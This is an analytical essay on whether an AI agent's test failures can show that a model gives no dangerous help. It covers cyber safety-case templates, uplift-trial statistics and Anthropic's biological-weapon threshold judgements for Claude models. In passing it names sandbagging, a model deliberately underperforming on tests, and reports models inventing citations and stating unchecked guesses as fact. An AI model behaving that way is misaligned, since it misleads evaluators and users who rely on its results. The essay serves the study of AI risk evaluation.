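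On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. This resembles the division of work in the Bun project and the espionage campaign. Anthropic looked separately at sessions that ran into trouble, meaning errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. It counted a success as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests.

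| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Novices got something useful out of most sessions that ran into trouble, but they were much less likely than experts to finish with a verified success and more likely to give up. Experts did only slightly better than intermediate users. If the same held for dangerous tasks, a moderately skilled attacker might get nearly as much from an agent as an expert would. But ordinary coding is weak evidence for that, because programmers usually get quick feedback and these users had no reason to hide what they were doing.

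Anthropic compared sessions on similar work of similar value, in the same month and subject, by users in the same broad occupational group. This removes some differences between novices and experts, but others may remain because users did not acquire their expertise at random. The ratings may also exaggerate the gap. The model inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less knowledgeable than they were.

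## Whether agent failures can support a claim that a model gives no dangerous help

To claim that a model gives no dangerous help, a developer has to infer from test results what people could do with the model. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues worked through every step of that reasoning for hacking, in a template that developers could fill in with their own results.

### From a feared harm to a test score

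Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They first separate known kinds of attack from new ones. Nobody can list new kinds in advance, so the developer has to watch for them after release and be ready to take the system offline. An open model can't be taken offline once people have downloaded it.

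For known attacks, the developer writes risk models. Each one specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer must test at least the risk models that demand the least sophisticated abilities. The reasoning is that a system that cannot enable these attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones.

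In the template by Goemans and colleagues, a non-expert gains uplift only by performing as well as an attacker of a higher tier, such as a cybersecurity apprentice. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 4 of 30 test problems and apprentices solve 12. A non-expert who solves 10 with the system has more than doubled their score, yet this doesn't count as uplift. This definition suits a developer who worries about new people becoming capable attackers, but it misses existing attackers who can now do more. Goemans and colleagues want later work to cover larger or more frequent attacks too.

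The developer then chooses proxy tasks. The example uses one set of capture-the-flag exercises on finding weaknesses and another on exploiting them. Failure on these tasks has to imply that the real attack is out of reach. To set the pass marks, the developer needs to know how well real people in each tier do without the system.

Testers can give the tasks to an agent alone, to an agent overseen by an evaluator, or to people chatting with the model. Goemans and colleagues include agents because a technically skilled attacker could build one that achieves more than the attacker would by chatting. They work out the overseen setting in detail, and the human partner in that setting is a professional tester, not an attacker.

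Finally, the developer has to show that the testers brought out what the model can do. Testers keep improving the instructions, tools and training until they see no more spurious failures and further work helps little. The developer also has to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail. For example, developers have a commercial incentive to choose tasks their system does badly on, and a state may have better data for training the model than the testers do. Goemans and colleagues also assume some claims without evidence, such as that they have identified every important way of underestimating a model. They acknowledge that the lack of reliable data from uplift trials makes an inability case less credible.

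The rule about testing the easiest risk models is especially problematic when people work with the model, because the model may not help the least skilled attackers most. If its usefulness grows with the user's expertise, a test with novices could show no uplift even though experts gain a great deal.

### How much confidence such a case earns

AISI, which helped to write the template, considers it a good argument for systems of low enough capability. It says confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds, because small doubts about the tests, the pass marks or sandbagging then matter more. For more capable systems, a developer would also have to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse. That argument would still need some claims about what the system can't do, such as cause harm intentionally.

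In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put a number on that confidence for a small part of the hacking template with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole part, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the whole part would be only about 70 per cent. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 per cent confidence in judgements about uncertain future events.

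The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them is false. Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim might support it better than a single argument. If two independent arguments are each 80 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that both are unsound is 4 per cent. But arguments about the same model are seldom independent. If testers never learned how to get good work from a model, the agent's score and the results of an uplift trial could both be too low.

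Barrett and colleagues also had trouble finding credible probabilities for the components. They had language models act as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel gives estimates over several rounds. Others can repeat this procedure, but that doesn't make the estimates accurate. It is probably most useful for showing a developer which uncertainties to reduce first.

### "The agent failed, so people gain nothing"

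The simplest argument is that if an agent fails at the test tasks, people would gain nothing from the model. This holds only if the tasks are easier than causing the real harm, the testers brought out the model's full ability, and a person does no better with the model than without it. Testing the agent provides no evidence about the last condition.

In the notice-and-repair model, if an agent never succeeds alone, the joint success rate is *n* × *r*, provided no later fault stops the run. For the novice in the earlier invented example, this rate is 81 per cent if every run stops at an execution failure and 8 per cent if every run stops at a flawed plan. If novices without the agent succeed 10 per cent of the time, they gain 71 points in the first case and nothing in the second, although the agent's own score is zero in both. The agent's failures therefore support a claim of no dangerous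 help only if *n* × *r* is no greater than the person's unaided success rate.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to this kind of reasoning. They regard tests of dangerous capabilities as tests of a person and an AI system together, and write that focusing on the AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks". They give no measurements to support this claim. Their paper is mainly about beneficial uses, and they argue that researchers steer AI towards replacing workers by comparing systems only with unaided people.

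Comparisons give more mixed evidence than "greatly" suggests. In the university hacking contest, the best agent solved two more challenges when a skilled person stepped in. But on several biology tests, novices working with models scored well below the best models alone, so a test of the agent alone would have overstated what the novices achieved. In RAND's studies, later agents quickly finished attack chains that almost no assisted person had completed.

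Agent tests are also practical, since testers can easily repeat one like RAND's second on every new model, whereas a laboratory trial takes months. Where agents outperform assisted people, an agent's success gives an earlier warning than a trial with people, and a malicious user can let the agent do the work. An agent's success is therefore good evidence of danger, but its failure is much weaker evidence of safety.

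Agent failures can still support the claim when the model is very weak. If an agent fails tasks far easier than causing the real harm, even after testers have removed the easily fixed faults, a human partner would have to do nearly all the work, and the model would probably help little more than a search engine. Kulveit and colleagues also accept agent tests as a first screen, and say that they measure something different from tests with people.

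### "The agent failed for a reason this partner cannot absorb"

A more careful developer would say why the agent failed and who would use it. For example, the developer might claim that a model's attack plans are flawed in ways that people without security training can't detect or repair. This argument at least addresses whether a human partner could make up for the agent's failures.

Agent failures can support a claim that a model gives no dangerous help only if testers can sort the faults reliably, and they have no reliable way to do so. The order of the checks can change how a fault is classified, as in the database study, and a model that seems to lack knowledge may show it when reviewing the work. One fault can also hide another, but this matters less here than for a claim that a partner would succeed, because a hidden second fault only makes failure more likely. The greater danger is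 that there is a way around the fault, such as the one Claude Opus 4.5 found when it failed to get a password.

The argument also depends on the partner staying the same. A novice can learn, recruit someone who knows more, or use software that already contains an expert's solution, as Incalmo's users could. An argument about one novice with one chat window is of little use for judging a group that can do all three.

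Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure of each of five independent premises: that the testers found the real cause of the failures, that no other route avoids it, that the partner could not repair it, that the partner would get no better help, and that no available software supplies the missing part. The probability that all five are true is only 59 per cent. The developer could raise that figure by basing the claim on a weakness that blocks every route, or by studying people who resemble the users it is worried about instead of guessing what they could repair.

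### "A trial found no uplift"

A trial with people avoids much of the guesswork, because it doesn't matter why the participants failed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the case for measuring harmful uplift directly. The paper recommends at least three groups, with people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. It defines two ratios, where *H* is the score of people alone, *AI* the score of the model alone and *HAI* their joint score:

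uplift ratio = *HAI* / *H*

synergy ratio = *HAI* / (the larger of *H* and *AI*).

The uplift ratio can be above 1 while the synergy ratio is below 1. Novices in the SecureBio and Scale AI study had an uplift ratio of about 3.5 across all the tests, but their synergy ratio on the molecular biology test was at most about 0.5. The uplift ratio matters for what novices can do with a model, and the synergy ratio shows whether their own contribution helped.

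If anyone succeeds with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the uplift ratio is infinite. The paper treats this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability and needs the closest scrutiny. That is sensible in a large trial, but in a small one, a single lucky success in the AI group could make the ratio infinite.

The paper also objects to treating a non-significant result as proof of safety, and recommends the stricter equivalence test. The laboratory trial would have failed that test if the limit were a doubling of the completion rate, but passed with an uplift ratio of 5, the paper's own example of the smallest worrying effect. Yet a ratio just under 5 would mean completion rising from 6.6 to nearly 33 per cent of novices, which most people would call a large effect. The choice of limit can therefore decide the result, and it should depend on how much harm one success could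 do.

Methodologists disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, rather than the usual 0.05, to prevent false discoveries. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* keeps the usual threshold and recommends a 95 per cent chance of detecting a worrying effect. By the standard formula, the stricter threshold requires about 50 per cent more participants for the same chance of detection. Without the extra participants, more trials of dangerous models would find no significant effect. The disagreement matters less in an equivalence test, where a stricter threshold makes safety harder to claim.

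For a null result to be reassuring, the trial also needs participants as skilled and determined as real attackers, and a comparison group that did not use AI. If people in that group secretly use a model, the measured uplift shrinks and the trial looks more reassuring than it should. The *Principles* paper lists this as a threat to such trials, along with model updates during a trial. It advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of people, task and system.

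That configuration soon goes out of date. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests using data from earlier trials to forecast the uplift of new models from their public benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the forecast crosses a limit. But each trial gives only one or a few uplift values, so fitting a formula with several benchmarks would take many trials. The forecast also assumes that people use new models much as they used old ones, so a formula fitted to people chatting with a model wouldn't show what happens when the model runs its own commands.

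Kulveit and colleagues propose a compromise in which testers use cheap solo benchmarks on every version, AI stand-ins for human users while they improve a system, and real participants before it is deployed. They warn that the stand-ins probably understate people's biases and fatigue. This is a serious limitation here because both affect whether a novice notices a wrong answer. Stand-ins may be more useful for finding situations where uplift is possible than for showing that it is absent.

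### Anthropic's judgements on novel weapons

Anthropic has to make such judgements for each major model. Its policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons, and the second if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

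Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, treats the model as having crossed the first threshold and relies on safeguards rather than on a claim that the model can't give dangerous help. Tests of the model working alone would not have supported that claim. For example, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of virology problems that include images, while experts averaged 0.221.

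Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the second threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The strongest contrary evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Graders estimated that the plans, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

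Anthropic reads the result as a sign that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. But if the six teams were equally good, general biologists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

However, Anthropic cites weaknesses that biologists and chemists saw while working with the model. It considers weak open-ended ideation and poor strategic judgement the most disqualifying, and expects better scaffolds and instructions to reduce some other weaknesses. The table divides poor strategic judgement into two parts, and its last column is an inference about a well-resourced team that lacks a leading specialist.

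| Weakness of Mythos 5 | Anthropic's view | Could the team absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom produces new ideas | Disqualifying | Only if its members have good ideas of their own and can judge the model's |
| Accepts the user's framing and carries out plans after spotting flaws in them | Disqualifying | Partly, since expert reviewers made it revise its plans |
| Overlooks how errors add up over a long project | Disqualifying | Only with experience of such projects |
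| Invents citations and data | Probably fixable | Yes, by checking them |
| Loses track of constraints in long sessions | Probably fixable | Yes, by restating them |

Anthropic therefore argues from the partner's limits. It separates faults that a better scaffold would fix from failures of understanding, and holds that a team without the specialist can't make up for failures of understanding. The evidence is better than transcripts of solo runs, because people tried to get useful work out of the model and reported where it fell short. But they were experts, and the table suggests that a good team could make up for some of the poor judgement. The argument is strongest for ideation, if the missing specialist would have supplied the new ideas.

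The conclusion is also narrower than "no dangerous help". Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that it would probably raise an expert team's chances of developing a novel weapon. A model can do both without replacing a leading specialist. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier wording of the threshold covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Under that wording, the evidence that Mythos 5 speeds up expert teams would have counted more directly toward the threshold.

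The same distinction appears in Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 cannot replace the company's researchers. From 886 everyday uses, Anthropic collected failures such as 41 cases in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In one case, the user's doubts exposed three errors in the model's review of an incident. An attentive expert made up for the weakness, so the example supports the claim that the model can't replace the expert, but not that it is of no use to one.

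Anthropic gives two further reasons for caution about high scores. AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests, and getting the best science from a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often repeated attempts. The second reason would matter a lot if the threshold concerned a lone novice, but it matters less here because a well-resourced team could hire someone good at using models, as happened in the crop exercise. Chemists who knew more also got more out of Mythos 5, which is the pattern that undermines testing only the easiest risk models.

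Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had passed the first threshold but not the second. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the company attributed the model's weaker biology to two faults, unproductive checking of its own work and over-engineered designs. He thinks a smart user could compensate for both. He is probably right about the checking, which a user can cut short, but simplifying a design takes enough knowledge to see which parts it doesn't need.

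Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of replacing rare experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that this judgement depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. This dependence is partly a strength, because tests of the model working alone could not show which of its failures a human team would make up for. It also makes the judgement slow to repeat and hard for outsiders to check.

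By the time it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, Anthropic was arguing partly by comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. The comparison is reasonable for models this similar, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement, including one about which weaknesses an expert team could make up for. Anthropic did give Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.
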